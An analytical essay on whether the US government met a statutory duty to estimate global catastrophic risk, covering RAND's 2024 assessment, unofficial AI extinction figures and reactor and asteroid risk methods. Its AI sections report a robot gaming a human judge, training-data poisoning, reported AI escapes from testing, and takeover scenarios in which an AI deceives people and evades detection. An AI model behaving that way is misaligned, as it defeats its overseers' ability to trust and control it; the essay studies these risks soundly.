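The statute joins its paragraphs with "and", so it requires the explanation in paragraph (5) in addition to the estimates. The department could argue that Congress, by asking for an explanation of what limits the assessment of cumulative risk, must have expected the estimates to be poor, and would perhaps accept a good explanation in place of a number. But the statute doesn't require a single number, so a wide range with an account of the experts' disagreements would arguably comply.

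### What the department commissioned

The department's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA jointly requested the RAND study, and the directorate paid for it. RAND announced the result in its newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the department's own deadline. The study covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Under the disclaimer mentioned earlier, its findings need not match the department's policy.

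Willis and colleagues worked from published, unclassified literature. On 11 September 2023, they searched research databases by keyword for work published since January 2013, and gave the results to six teams, one for each hazard. Each team described how a disaster could happen, what its effects would be, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was. The consequences fell into four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings.

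Willis and colleagues did not convene experts to produce new probabilities. Their introduction lists the GCRMA activities they took on, which include estimating the likelihood of each threat "where reasonably feasible and credible", the wording of paragraph (2), but not the cumulative estimate from paragraph (1). They describe the work as input that FEMA had requested, so the Department of Homeland Security may have left the cumulative estimate out of the assignment, or the researchers may have dropped it. RAND's catalog entry for the book likewise offers estimates of each risk only "where feasible".

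### Six entries and one sum

The summary table in the report has a column for likelihood. The 30-year figures below come from simple arithmetic on its entries.

| Hazard | Likelihood according to Willis and colleagues | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Supereruption | 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about once in 15,000 years | About 0.2% |
| Large asteroid, about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | About 3 in a million |
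| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80% | No agreed figure |
| Severe climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Not calculable from that entry |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | None |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | None |

The chance of a supereruption over 30 years is 1 − (1 − 0.000067)³⁰, or about 30 times the yearly chance. The yearly chance comes from two kinds of record. Geologists dated volcanic deposits, corrected for those that have eroded or that nobody has found, and estimated that supereruptions occur about 17,000 years apart on average. Another team looked for layers of volcanic sulfur in ice from both Greenland and Antarctica and estimated an average gap of 14,300 years.

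These estimates are rough. The 95% interval around the 17,000-year figure runs from 5,200 to 48,000 years, so the chance over 30 years could be from 0.06% to 0.6%. Some older estimates put the gap at several hundred thousand years.

The asteroid figure is a long-run average and is probably too high for the next 30 years. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids larger than a kilometer that could hit Earth, and none of the ones they have found threatens it in the next century or so.

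For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues list other people's forecasts. The mathematician Martin Hellman puts the chance at around 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, that would be about 26% over 30 years, with a range of 9% to 60%. Forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute are much lower. Specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4%, and "superforecasters", people with good forecasting records, put it at 0.83%, which is still about four times the volcano figure.

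The two natural hazards together come to about 0.2%, with the asteroid adding almost nothing. If the true figure for AI were one in a million, the total for all three would still be about 0.2%. If it were 5%, the total would be about 5.2%. Without a figure for AI, the cumulative total that Congress ordered can't be calculated. The report supports only a minimum of about 0.2%, and even that assumes that any supereruption would be a global catastrophe. The researchers think such an eruption could kill hundreds of millions of people or more, mostly through hunger, but they have low confidence in that estimate.

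These are all probabilities that an event happens, not that it kills everyone. Humans survived the Toba supereruption in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago and the Taupō supereruption in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometers across, not 3. The nuclear chapter concludes that no plausible use of past or present arsenals could cause human extinction. The report therefore gives little information about how likely extinction is from any cause, though Congress asked about existential risk as well as catastrophe.

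### How AI could cause a catastrophe, and the evidence for it

Willis and colleagues treat AI as different in kind from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to "pouring gas on a fire". They say malicious people can use AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI can steer important systems toward goals that people don't share.

Much of the chapter explains why AI systems go wrong, and the evidence for this part is good. In one experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball. A person watching through a camera judged whether it had succeeded. The robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab and earned the reward. Other researchers corrupted a model by tampering with as little as 0.1% of its training data. Others put stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car's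 vision system failed to recognize the sign.

The link from such failures to a global catastrophe is much weaker. On nuclear war, the chapter suggests that a government might trust its AI and sensors to find all of an enemy's missiles, and so risk a first strike. This is plausible, but the support is mostly strategic reasoning. On economic collapse, the chapter cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in a day in 2012 because of faulty software. The loss hurt the firm badly but was not a global catastrophe.

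For pandemics, the chapter relies partly on an experiment with a drug-discovery program. Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the program to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and it then proposed new molecules for chemical weapons. Urbina said that anyone with modest programming skills could repeat this, but that making the molecules would be another barrier. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the experiment is better evidence about chemical attacks than about pandemics.

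The researchers did compare likelihoods for environmental damage, but they offered no calculation. They thought AI was about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are to cause one, "which seems high as it is".

They were most skeptical about an AI takeover. They called its likelihood over a period such as 100 years "unknowable" and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They said it was unclear how a catastrophe would follow even if people lost control of a very capable system, and that such scenarios were still "thought exercises".

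This is the nearest the report comes to a 30-year judgment on loss of control. It should not be read as a probability close to zero, because a lack of compelling evidence that something could happen is different from evidence that it won't. In a footnote on a different point, the researchers warn that "Low confidence is not a proxy for low probability".

The 30-year judgment also has thin support. Its footnote cites an article on whether AI could be conscious and a paper questioning whether models gain new abilities suddenly. But a machine could take control without being conscious, and an ability that grows gradually can still become dangerous.

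The evidence has also changed since 2024, because AI companies have disclosed escapes from testing. These were far from a takeover, but they showed that one step in the scenario is not purely hypothetical.

The chapter does cite estimates from surveys and other research. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. A 2016 survey gave the same figure, and a similar survey from 2019 gave 2%. In another study, 80 participants, including 32 with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

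Willis and colleagues present these numbers as evidence of what AI researchers believe and don't adopt them. That is reasonable, but they were less strict about nuclear war, where the summary table gives the range of other people's estimates. They could have written "surveys range from 2% to 5%" in the AI row, with a warning about how reliable the surveys were.

### Why the researchers avoided probabilities

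A section of one chapter, "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", argues that there is too little evidence to estimate many of these risks. AI is entirely new, supereruptions have happened only rarely and long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change.

When data are scarce, analysts usually turn to expert elicitation. The researchers thought it "would likely fall short" for risks that are very new or very poorly understood, and said they would have low confidence in probabilities from any source for the foreseeable future. Their doubts also apply to the law itself, because paragraph (1) asks only for expert estimates.

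The lack of evidence is a strong reason to distrust any single figure for AI, but a weaker reason to give no figure at all, since paragraph (2) calls for "associated uncertainties" along with each estimate. The volcano entry, for example, gives a central figure even though the interval around one of its sources spans a factor of nine. However, geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, and there are no AI catastrophes to count. An honest range for AI might be so wide that Congress would learn almost nothing from it.

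The researchers also argued that the six risks come from processes too different to compare. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but a nuclear war depends on decisions that leaders haven't made yet. Analysts often rank risks by multiplying probability by consequence, but the researchers wrote that putting these two on one scale would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

This is a good argument against ranking the six hazards by a single score, but Congress didn't ask for a ranking. It asked for likelihood and consequences separately, so nobody had to multiply them. The argument does apply to the cumulative total, which would combine a frequency estimated from rock and ice records with opinions about AI. A reader who saw only the total couldn't tell how much of it came from geology. The department could solve this by publishing the separate estimates alongside the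 total.

The researchers offered step-by-step accounts of how a disaster would unfold, which some scientists call storylines, instead of probabilities. A storyline can show officials where to intervene. If synthesizing a molecule is the hard part of making a weapon, officials can watch the laboratories and suppliers, regardless of how likely an attempt is. But they can't use a storyline to determine how much money that effort deserves compared with, say, flood defenses.

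The RAND report's assessment of AI also reflects a school of thought. The AI chapter defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. That definition comes from a book by Robert Lempert, who worked on the report, and two colleagues. Researchers in this tradition look for plans that hold up in many possible futures, so they need a probability less than an insurer does.

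Willis and colleagues use "aleatory" and "epistemic" in almost the opposite way from most risk analysts, which could confuse readers who know other risk studies. Most analysts use "aleatory" for chance variation that remains however much anyone learns, like the next roll of a fair die, and "epistemic" for ignorance that study can reduce, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded. For Willis and colleagues, aleatory uncertainty concerns things that people know or could find out, and epistemic uncertainty concerns things that are "both unknown and not knowable". They give the likelihood of nuclear war as an example of epistemic uncertainty. A nuclear engineer would take that to mean that more research could narrow the estimate, but they mean that nobody can know the true probability.

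### Whether the report met the law

The Secretary has the duty to report, so RAND could neither fulfill nor break it. The comparison below shows how far the department could have relied on RAND's work.

| Section 823(b) requires | Willis and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| (1) Expert estimates of cumulative risk over 30 years | None |
| (2) Analysis of the most concerning threats, with estimates where feasible and credible | Six threats, with no summary figure for pandemics or AI |
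| (3) A comprehensive list of threats, even very unlikely ones | Six threats, and a note that others could emerge |
| (4) Technical assessments and lay explanations | A chapter on each threat |
| (5) An explanation of what limits the assessment | Discussions of evidence and uncertainty throughout |
| (6) A ten-year forecast, in words and in numbers | The direction of change for each threat; for AI, upward by an unknown amount |
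| (7) Proposals for better assessment in future | A research agenda and methods for planning under uncertainty |
| (8) Recommendations for legislation, as appropriate | General recommendations, but no proposed legislation |

Omitting an estimate for AI was probably lawful. Paragraph (2) lets the Secretary leave out a figure that isn't credible, and the researchers explained at length why they thought no figure for AI would be. Omitting the cumulative estimates is harder to defend, because paragraph (1) has no such exception. If the department sent Congress only RAND's report, it didn't supply the cumulative estimates that the GCRMA requires, and it supplied the rest ten months late.

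A bad total could be worse than none, because newspapers might repeat it as the government's official probability of catastrophe. Congress asked for the estimates despite that risk, and the department could reduce it by publishing a range and explaining its reasoning.

Willis and colleagues wrote that their analyses would help in "informing FEMA's response to the GCRMA", so they expected the government to produce something of its own. Neither their report nor the text of the law shows whether the Secretary sent the four committees a separate report, with or without a figure for AI.

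It is also unclear what became of the response annex. PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, an online copy of section 824, still included the duty in September 2026. This suggests that Congress hadn't repealed the duty, but it doesn't show whether anyone had carried it out.

The annex could be useful in an AI catastrophe even without an estimate of how likely one is. Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. But the annex has to work whatever the cause. People without power and clean water need the same help whether an AI system, a foreign army or a volcano cut them off. It would do nothing against extinction, and probably little against a permanent loss of control.

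The next report is due by December 2033. Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning was about the end of this decade, so it will have proved right or wrong by then. A ten-year interval suits volcanoes, whose yearly odds of erupting hardly change, much better than it suits AI. But the Secretary could send Congress a new assessment at any time, and Congress could amend section 823 to require one sooner.

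## Numbers that are mistaken for official estimates

Because the government hasn't published the estimates Congress ordered, people who want a federal figure for AI have used substitutes. An agency head once gave a number on a podcast, a State Department contractor collected some from AI company staff, and amateur forecasters tried to guess what the government would say. Readers have also treated documents without any figure as estimates because they had a federal name on them.

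An estimate counts as official here if a federal institution has adopted it and it comes with a named event, a time span and a method. It can be a range, or a phrase such as "very unlikely" if the agency has tied the phrase to a range of probabilities, as the intelligence agencies do.

An institution that adopts a figure has to defend it before Congress or in court, and can't later dismiss it as a contractor's opinion. Unless the event and time span are stated, nobody can compare the figure with another or check whether it was right. Readers also need the method to tell whether the number comes from counted cases, a model or somebody's judgment. The method doesn't have to be good, so the average of twenty experts' guesses would qualify if the agency explained that this was what it had published.

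The tests don't measure accuracy, and a careful private estimate may well be more accurate than any estimate an agency would endorse. Federal earthquake forecasts pass all four tests, so it is possible to meet them.

### Percentages without an institution behind them

In November 2023, a host of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan for her P(doom). Khan then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. She replied that she had to stay an optimist and offered roughly 15%. Lists of well-known people's P(doom) figures still include hers, usually with her title beside it.

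Her answer fails every test. The FTC takes positions by a vote of its commissioners, and they never voted on her estimate. Neither Khan nor the host defined doom or set a date for it. She gave no method beyond a wish to be optimistic, so she may have had a higher number in mind.

The missing date alone makes the figure very hard to use. A 15% probability spread evenly over ten years is about 1.6% a year, but over the rest of the century it is about 0.2% a year.

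The State Department's case is more complicated because the department commissioned a study of AI risks from Gladstone AI in November 2022. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded the year before. The study cost $250,000, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Gladstone's staff interviewed more than 200 people, including AI company executives, national security officials and specialists in weapons of mass destruction, and released the resulting action plan on 11 March 2024.

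The most quoted line in the plan is that advanced AI could, in the worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species", but it does not indicate how likely that is. In a companion survey of the research, Gladstone AI came a little closer to a forecast, calling it "very likely" that AI systems would show at least some of the capabilities it was concerned about within three years. The firm also warned that systems beyond some unknown threshold might become hard to control, but it described this only as "a risk".

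The plan includes private estimates from technical staff at leading AI companies. Gladstone asked them for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The firm described the estimates as informal and probably biased, and people who agree to talk privately about catastrophe may also be more worried than their colleagues.

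Those answers come closer to meeting the tests than Khan's. They have a time span, a method of sorts and an event, though the event is vague, since the permanent loss of a single species could count as global and irreversible. No such incident happened in 2024, the year they covered, but this hardly counts against the estimates, because even the most pessimistic respondent thought the year would probably pass without one. If the risk had stayed at 20% a year, the chance of no incident from 2024 through 2026 would still have been about one in two.

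The US government has not adopted these numbers. The action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), states on its cover that its views "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the US government. A State Department official repeated this to CNN when the plan came out, while confirming that the department had commissioned it. The plan's disclaimer is firmer than the one on RAND's 2024 assessment for Homeland Security, which says the results "do not necessarily reflect" official opinion.

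Neither statement stopped the misreading. TweakTown first correctly described the report as commissioned by the State Department, but a few sentences later called it "The US State Department report". A department can commission a study because it has no view yet, and doing so does not commit it to the findings. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that the plan contained "a lot of hype" as well as "a lot of real-world threats".

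### Extinction scenarios without a probability

In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas posted an article about AI and living standards. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, the bank revised it in November, and its chart then spread widely among investors and people in policy. The chart shows American output per person since 1870, with several lines continuing to 2050. One follows the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which would leave the average person only a few thousand dollars better off by 2050. A third rises steeply in a scenario where machines end scarcity, and the last falls to zero in a scenario where humans go extinct.

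In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr label both extreme lines hypothetical. They say scientists take the bad scenario seriously, but they see "little empirical evidence" for giving either extreme "much weight". This is a skeptical judgment of likelihood. However, not giving a scenario "much weight" could mean putting its probability below 10% or below one in a million, and they don't say how they reached this judgment.

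A chart of scenarios also doesn't show how probable each one is, so a casual reader may give them all equal weight. The extinction line isn't the result of a calculation, because if nobody is left, output per person is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. It would have been more sensible to plot total output.

The article ends with a notice that its views are the authors' own and not those of the Dallas bank or the Federal Reserve System. In *Who's right about AI*, Thornhill names the two authors but still attributes the singularity scenarios to "the bank". Even if the bank had adopted the chart, it would have been an unusual federal position, because the twelve regional Reserve Banks are corporations that Congress created and commercial banks formally own. The federal agency is the Board of Governors in Washington, which had no part in the article.

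*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is easy to confuse with the assessment RAND wrote for Homeland Security, released about six months earlier. The 2025 report was not part of the work Congress required under the GCRMA. Its sponsor doesn't determine whether it was official, since even the 2024 assessment, which Homeland Security paid for, didn't become the department's opinion.

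Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to refute it by working through three ways an AI might try to kill everyone.

They first considered nuclear war, and concluded that even an AI in control of every warhead would probably fail to kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. The smoke from burning cities would block less sunlight than the debris from the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs.

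They took engineered pandemics more seriously, but an AI would have difficulty killing the last fraction of a percent of people. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, more than enough to continue the species, and some of them would live in places the disease never reached. The AI would have to hunt these survivors down or prevent them from recovering.

The last scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Enough of them could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, but someone would have to manufacture enormous quantities without anyone intervening.

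The researchers used these cases to list what an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and be able to keep running after people were gone. They thought this would be extremely hard but did not rule it out, and they did not estimate its probability.

The RAND team's list overlaps a good deal with the four skills that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, thought a superintelligent system would need to kill everyone. Irving put the chance of that at roughly 50%. The RAND team didn't judge how likely each requirement is once the others are in place, which an analyst has to do to turn such a list into a percentage.

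Others have added a judgment about likelihood. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* carries a headline that AI "probably won't kill us all" and reports that Vermeer considers extinction possible but "highly unlikely". Vermeer does lean that way. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he wrote that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns than "AI doom", adding "at least to me". But the fact that something is hard to do doesn't necessarily make it unlikely. Landing on the Moon was extremely hard, yet twelve people have walked there because a government was determined to make it happen.

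The most substantial criticism of the RAND report comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which argues that an AI already in control would not need to cause extinction quickly. The AI could order one part of the population to kill another, as governments have done in past genocides, and deal with the survivors over centuries. In that case, the 800,000 people left by the pandemic would only delay extinction.

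This objection is strong if people lose control completely and permanently. The RAND researchers expected extinction to take long enough for people to notice and respond, which assumes they would still be able to respond. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether an AI could take power and keep it, and the number of warheads or the deadliness of a virus has little bearing on that. To get a probability from the RAND report, a federal agency would first have to estimate the chance of losing control.

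### A warning filed with a regulator

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic made public its plans to sell shares by filing an S-1 form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Risk factors fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) thinks no company in modern history has gone to "such existential extremes" in its warnings to investors.

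The sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing that prompted the headlines is more guarded than they suggest. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic gave no probability or date there, and didn't say that it shared the concerns.

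Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident would exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. This warning is about the size of the loss and doesn't imply a probability, since even a very improbable loss can be too large for insurers to cover.

Documents filed with the SEC appear on a government website under a government seal, which is probably why people mistake them for something the government has checked. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offense. The SEC's staff review whether a company has told investors what the law requires, but they don't investigate whether AI might cause human extinction.

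News coverage of the filing has nonetheless included numbers. Nolan's article gives chief executive Dario Amodei's P(doom), between 10% and 25%, a few lines after the company's warning. In September, after a draft had leaked, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) ran under a photograph whose caption gave the researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Both articles attribute the figures correctly, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had told a federal regulator that the risk was 10% or more.

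The filing isn't a good guide to the company's beliefs either. The legal incentive to list every danger encourages more alarming language, while the bankers selling the shares want the company to sound normal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". With pressure in both directions, nobody can infer a probability from the wording.

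### The forecast of a figure that never came

In March 2023, less than three months after the GCRMA became law, Barnett (2023) posted the question *What credence will the US government assign to existential risk from AI* on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. Forecasters had to predict the probability that the government would assign to an AI existential catastrophe in the next 30 years, if it assigned one before 2025. The 30 years match the period in section 823 of the law. Homeland Security's first report was due that December, which seemed to leave plenty of time before the 2025 cutoff.

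Twenty-two people forecast the figure a department would publish, and the community forecast stood at 0.00655, or about 0.7%. That number is easy to misread as their own estimate of the risk. Someone who put the risk at 20% could still have entered 0.7% because they expected a cautious department to publish a low figure.

Spread evenly over 30 years, the figure comes to about 1 in 4,600 a year. It is roughly three times the chance of a supereruption over the same period in RAND's 2024 assessment, and most supereruptions wouldn't cause extinction. If the forecasters had been right, the government would have ranked AI well above volcanoes as an extinction threat.

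The question closed on 1 January 2025 and resolved as "Ambiguous", which on Metaculus means that the available evidence doesn't settle the answer. The most likely reason is that there was no federal figure to score the forecasts against. RAND's assessment, published two months earlier, had called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". Resolving the question at zero would have been wrong, because declining to estimate a risk is different from estimating that there is none. Outsiders also couldn't be sure that Homeland Security hadn't sent Congress an unpublished report with a number in it.

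The forecasters may have been mistaken to trust the statute. The question asked for a number and gave them no way to predict that there would be none, so 0.7% was at best a forecast of the figure the government would give if it gave one. It doesn't show how likely they thought the department was to produce a figure at all.

The table applies the four tests to each case.

| Statement | Figure for AI | Adopted by a federal institution | Event | Time span | Method |
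|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's podcast answer | About 15% | No | "Doom", undefined | None | None |
| AI company staff, in Gladstone's action plan | 4% to 20% | No | Incident with global, irreversible effects | 2024 | Informal private answers |
| Dallas Fed chart | None | No | Extinction | To 2050 | Hypothetical line |
| RAND's 2025 report | None | No | Extinction | None | Scenarios, without probabilities |
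| Anthropic's filing | None | No | Catastrophic or existential harm | None | None |
| Metaculus forecast | About 0.7% | No | Existential catastrophe | 30 years | Forecasts of a future federal figure |

### Whether an official's own number shows what the government believes

Setting Khan's figure aside may seem too legalistic, since she ran a federal agency and officials' beliefs affect their work. If a dozen agency heads all put the chance of doom at 15%, it would be strange to insist that the government had no view just because nobody had signed a document.

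Khan's answer shows that in 2023 the head of a federal agency could publicly put the chance of doom at 15% and keep her job, even though a White House committee had advised in 2016 against letting such worries affect policy. But it is one answer, from someone who happened to be asked. Emil Michael at the Pentagon has called the extinction warnings a "doom loop", and President Trump has called them a hoax. Anyone who presents one of these three views as the government's has chosen the conclusion in advance. Averaging Khan's 15% with the zero implied by Trump's remark would not produce a government estimate either, because neither of them believes the result.

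The FTC investigates mergers and fraud, and nothing suggests that Khan knew more about the odds of extinction than a well-read member of the public. An official's number would be more informative if it were based on information the public lacks. A director of national intelligence, for example, might accidentally reveal the conclusion of a secret assessment.

In 2023, before he joined the government, Paul Christiano published an estimate of a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The Commerce Department hired him the following year to lead safety work at the institute that is now CAISI. It presumably knew about the estimate, which had drawn a lot of newspaper attention, and hiring him showed that it didn't consider such a view disqualifying. It probably wanted him because he had helped invent a leading method for training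 AI models. The institute never published his estimate or one of its own.

An agency's actions are usually better evidence of its position than what its leader says in interviews. Two months after the podcast, the FTC opened an inquiry into whether investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in smaller AI companies harmed competition. Khan's 15% estimate had no visible effect on the agency's work, but this doesn't prove she was insincere, because Congress never gave the FTC the job of preventing human extinction.

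An agency could find out what officials believe by anonymously surveying several hundred people who work on AI across the government, asking them all the same question with a defined event and a fixed date. The spread of their answers would probably be more informative than the average. The results would measure opinion inside the government, but publishing them wouldn't make them the government's estimate of the risk.

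## How the government puts numbers on other rare disasters

Some federal agencies have published probabilities for reactor accidents, asteroid strikes and the loss of a space shuttle, but none has published such a figure for AI. Physicists advising a government laboratory once put an upper limit on the chance that an experiment would destroy the Earth. An agency can get such a number by counting past events, feeding observations into a physical model, or breaking an accident into a chain of smaller failures whose rates engineers know. Some of these figures have held up well, and others were badly wrong.

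### Counting reactor accidents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, pays most attention to core damage, in which fuel overheats so badly that it could release enough radioactive material to harm the public. American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, have had one such accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC staff guide (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), compares that one accident with about 3,840 reactor-years of operation, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

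Simple division gives about 2.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. The staff used a statistical method that accounts for the uncertainty of estimating a rate from one accident, and got about 3 per 10,000, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 8 per 10,000.

The answer also depends on what people count. Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan suffered core damage in 2011, and analysts disagree about whether that was one accident or three. One analyst counted only reactors with similar containment buildings and found three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, or about 2 per 1,000 reactor-years. Others counted power reactors of every kind. The published estimates that Siu and colleagues compare differ by a factor of twenty, although they are all based on the same history.

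Estimating a rate is even harder when the event has never happened. No American reactor has had a "large early release", in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. The same method gives an average rate of 2 in 100,000 reactor-years, with a 90% range from 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000. The clean record is decent evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but it barely helps determine how far below. Siu and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumed before looking at the data.

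Counting is possible here because about a hundred broadly similar machines have run for decades under an agency that records their failures. RAND's figure for supereruptions also comes from counting past events, using evidence in rock and ice instead of agency records.

### Tracking an asteroid

NASA calculates a particular asteroid's path to get the odds that it will hit the Earth. Counting past impacts can't give those odds, because the asteroid will either hit on a given day or miss. Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth, and soon found that it might hit on 22 December 2032. The odds below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025).

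| When NASA gave the odds | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| First published figure | 1.2% |
| Next updates | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |
| Final update that month | 0.004% |

The 3.1% chance was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate changed because astronomers learned the asteroid's path more precisely, although the path itself stayed the same.

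Suppose, to simplify, that the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on a line 80 Earth-widths long, and that the Earth is somewhere on that line. The chance of a hit is 1 in 80, or about 1.2%. A few more nights of observation shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. Another night's data shortens the line to 20 Earth-widths, the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance falls to zero. In reality, the probability decreases gradually toward the edges of the region of possible positions, so the odds for 2024 YR4 fell over several days instead of all at once.

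Astronomers often see this rise and fall, according to Universe Today's *As Expected, the Threat from 2024 YR4 has Essentially Dropped to Zero*. The fall doesn't mean that NASA exaggerated on 18 February, because if the 3.1% was right, about 97 of every 100 asteroids with those odds should turn out to miss. To check NASA's method, someone would have to compare its odds with the outcomes for many asteroids.

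NASA could give a number because physicists understand gravity very well, telescopes could measure the asteroid's position night after night, and an asteroid doesn't react to being watched. Even so, the bright sky held up the work during the week around the full moon. The asteroid was between 130 and 300 feet across, so it might have devastated a city but was too small to threaten civilization.

### Following a chain of failures

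The NRC's staff think that accident counts are too crude for regulating reactors. A count doesn't account for differences in plants' design and location, or for anything that owners have fixed since 1979. The agency uses probabilistic risk assessment for decisions about a particular plant. This method breaks an accident into sequences of events, assigns a probability to each event and combines the probabilities.

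In a fact sheet on the method, the NRC explains that analysts first choose the outcome they want to prevent, usually core damage. They list everything that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each would happen. Then they work out which safety systems would have to fail next. They map these possibilities in an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a system can work or fail.

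A small example starts with a plant losing the outside electricity it needs to pump cooling water. Siu and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.05 a year for this, or once in 20 years on average. The other figures here are invented. Suppose the emergency diesel generators fail to start 1% of the time. If they start, there is a 0.02% chance that the pumps fail. If the generators don't start, there is a 10% chance that the crew fails to restore power before the fuel overheats.

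| After the outside power fails | Calculation | Chance per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators start and pumps work | 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.9998 | About 0.0495 | Safe |
| Generators start but pumps fail | 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.0002 | About 0.00001 | Core damage |
| Generators fail but crew restores power | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00045 | Safe |
| Generators fail and crew is too late | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00005 | Core damage |

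The two paths to core damage add up to about 6 in 100,000 a year. A full assessment adds up thousands or even millions of paths, including those that start with fires, floods and earthquakes.

The weak point is often the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose the 1% for the generators came from two machines that each fail one time in ten (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the two always fail together, the chance of losing both is 10%, and the last path in the table becomes ten times as likely. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

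Engineers can fill in the tree because parts such as pumps and generators fail often enough for people to count, even though core damage almost never happens. This lets them estimate the likelihood of core damage from the rates of many fairly common failures.

### How safe is safe enough

The NRC's 1986 safety goals also define how much risk is acceptable. An accident at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people nearby already face, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* puts the yearly risk of death in the United States at about 50 in 100,000 from accidents and 200 in 100,000 from cancer. At those rates, the goals allow about 5 extra sudden deaths and 20 extra cancer deaths a year per 10 million people near a plant.

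Checking a plant directly against these goals would require analysts to predict the wind, the evacuation and the radiation doses, so the agency uses simpler benchmarks. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release less than once in 100,000. At the imaginary plant in the table, power failures alone would account for more than half of the core-damage frequency that the benchmark allows.

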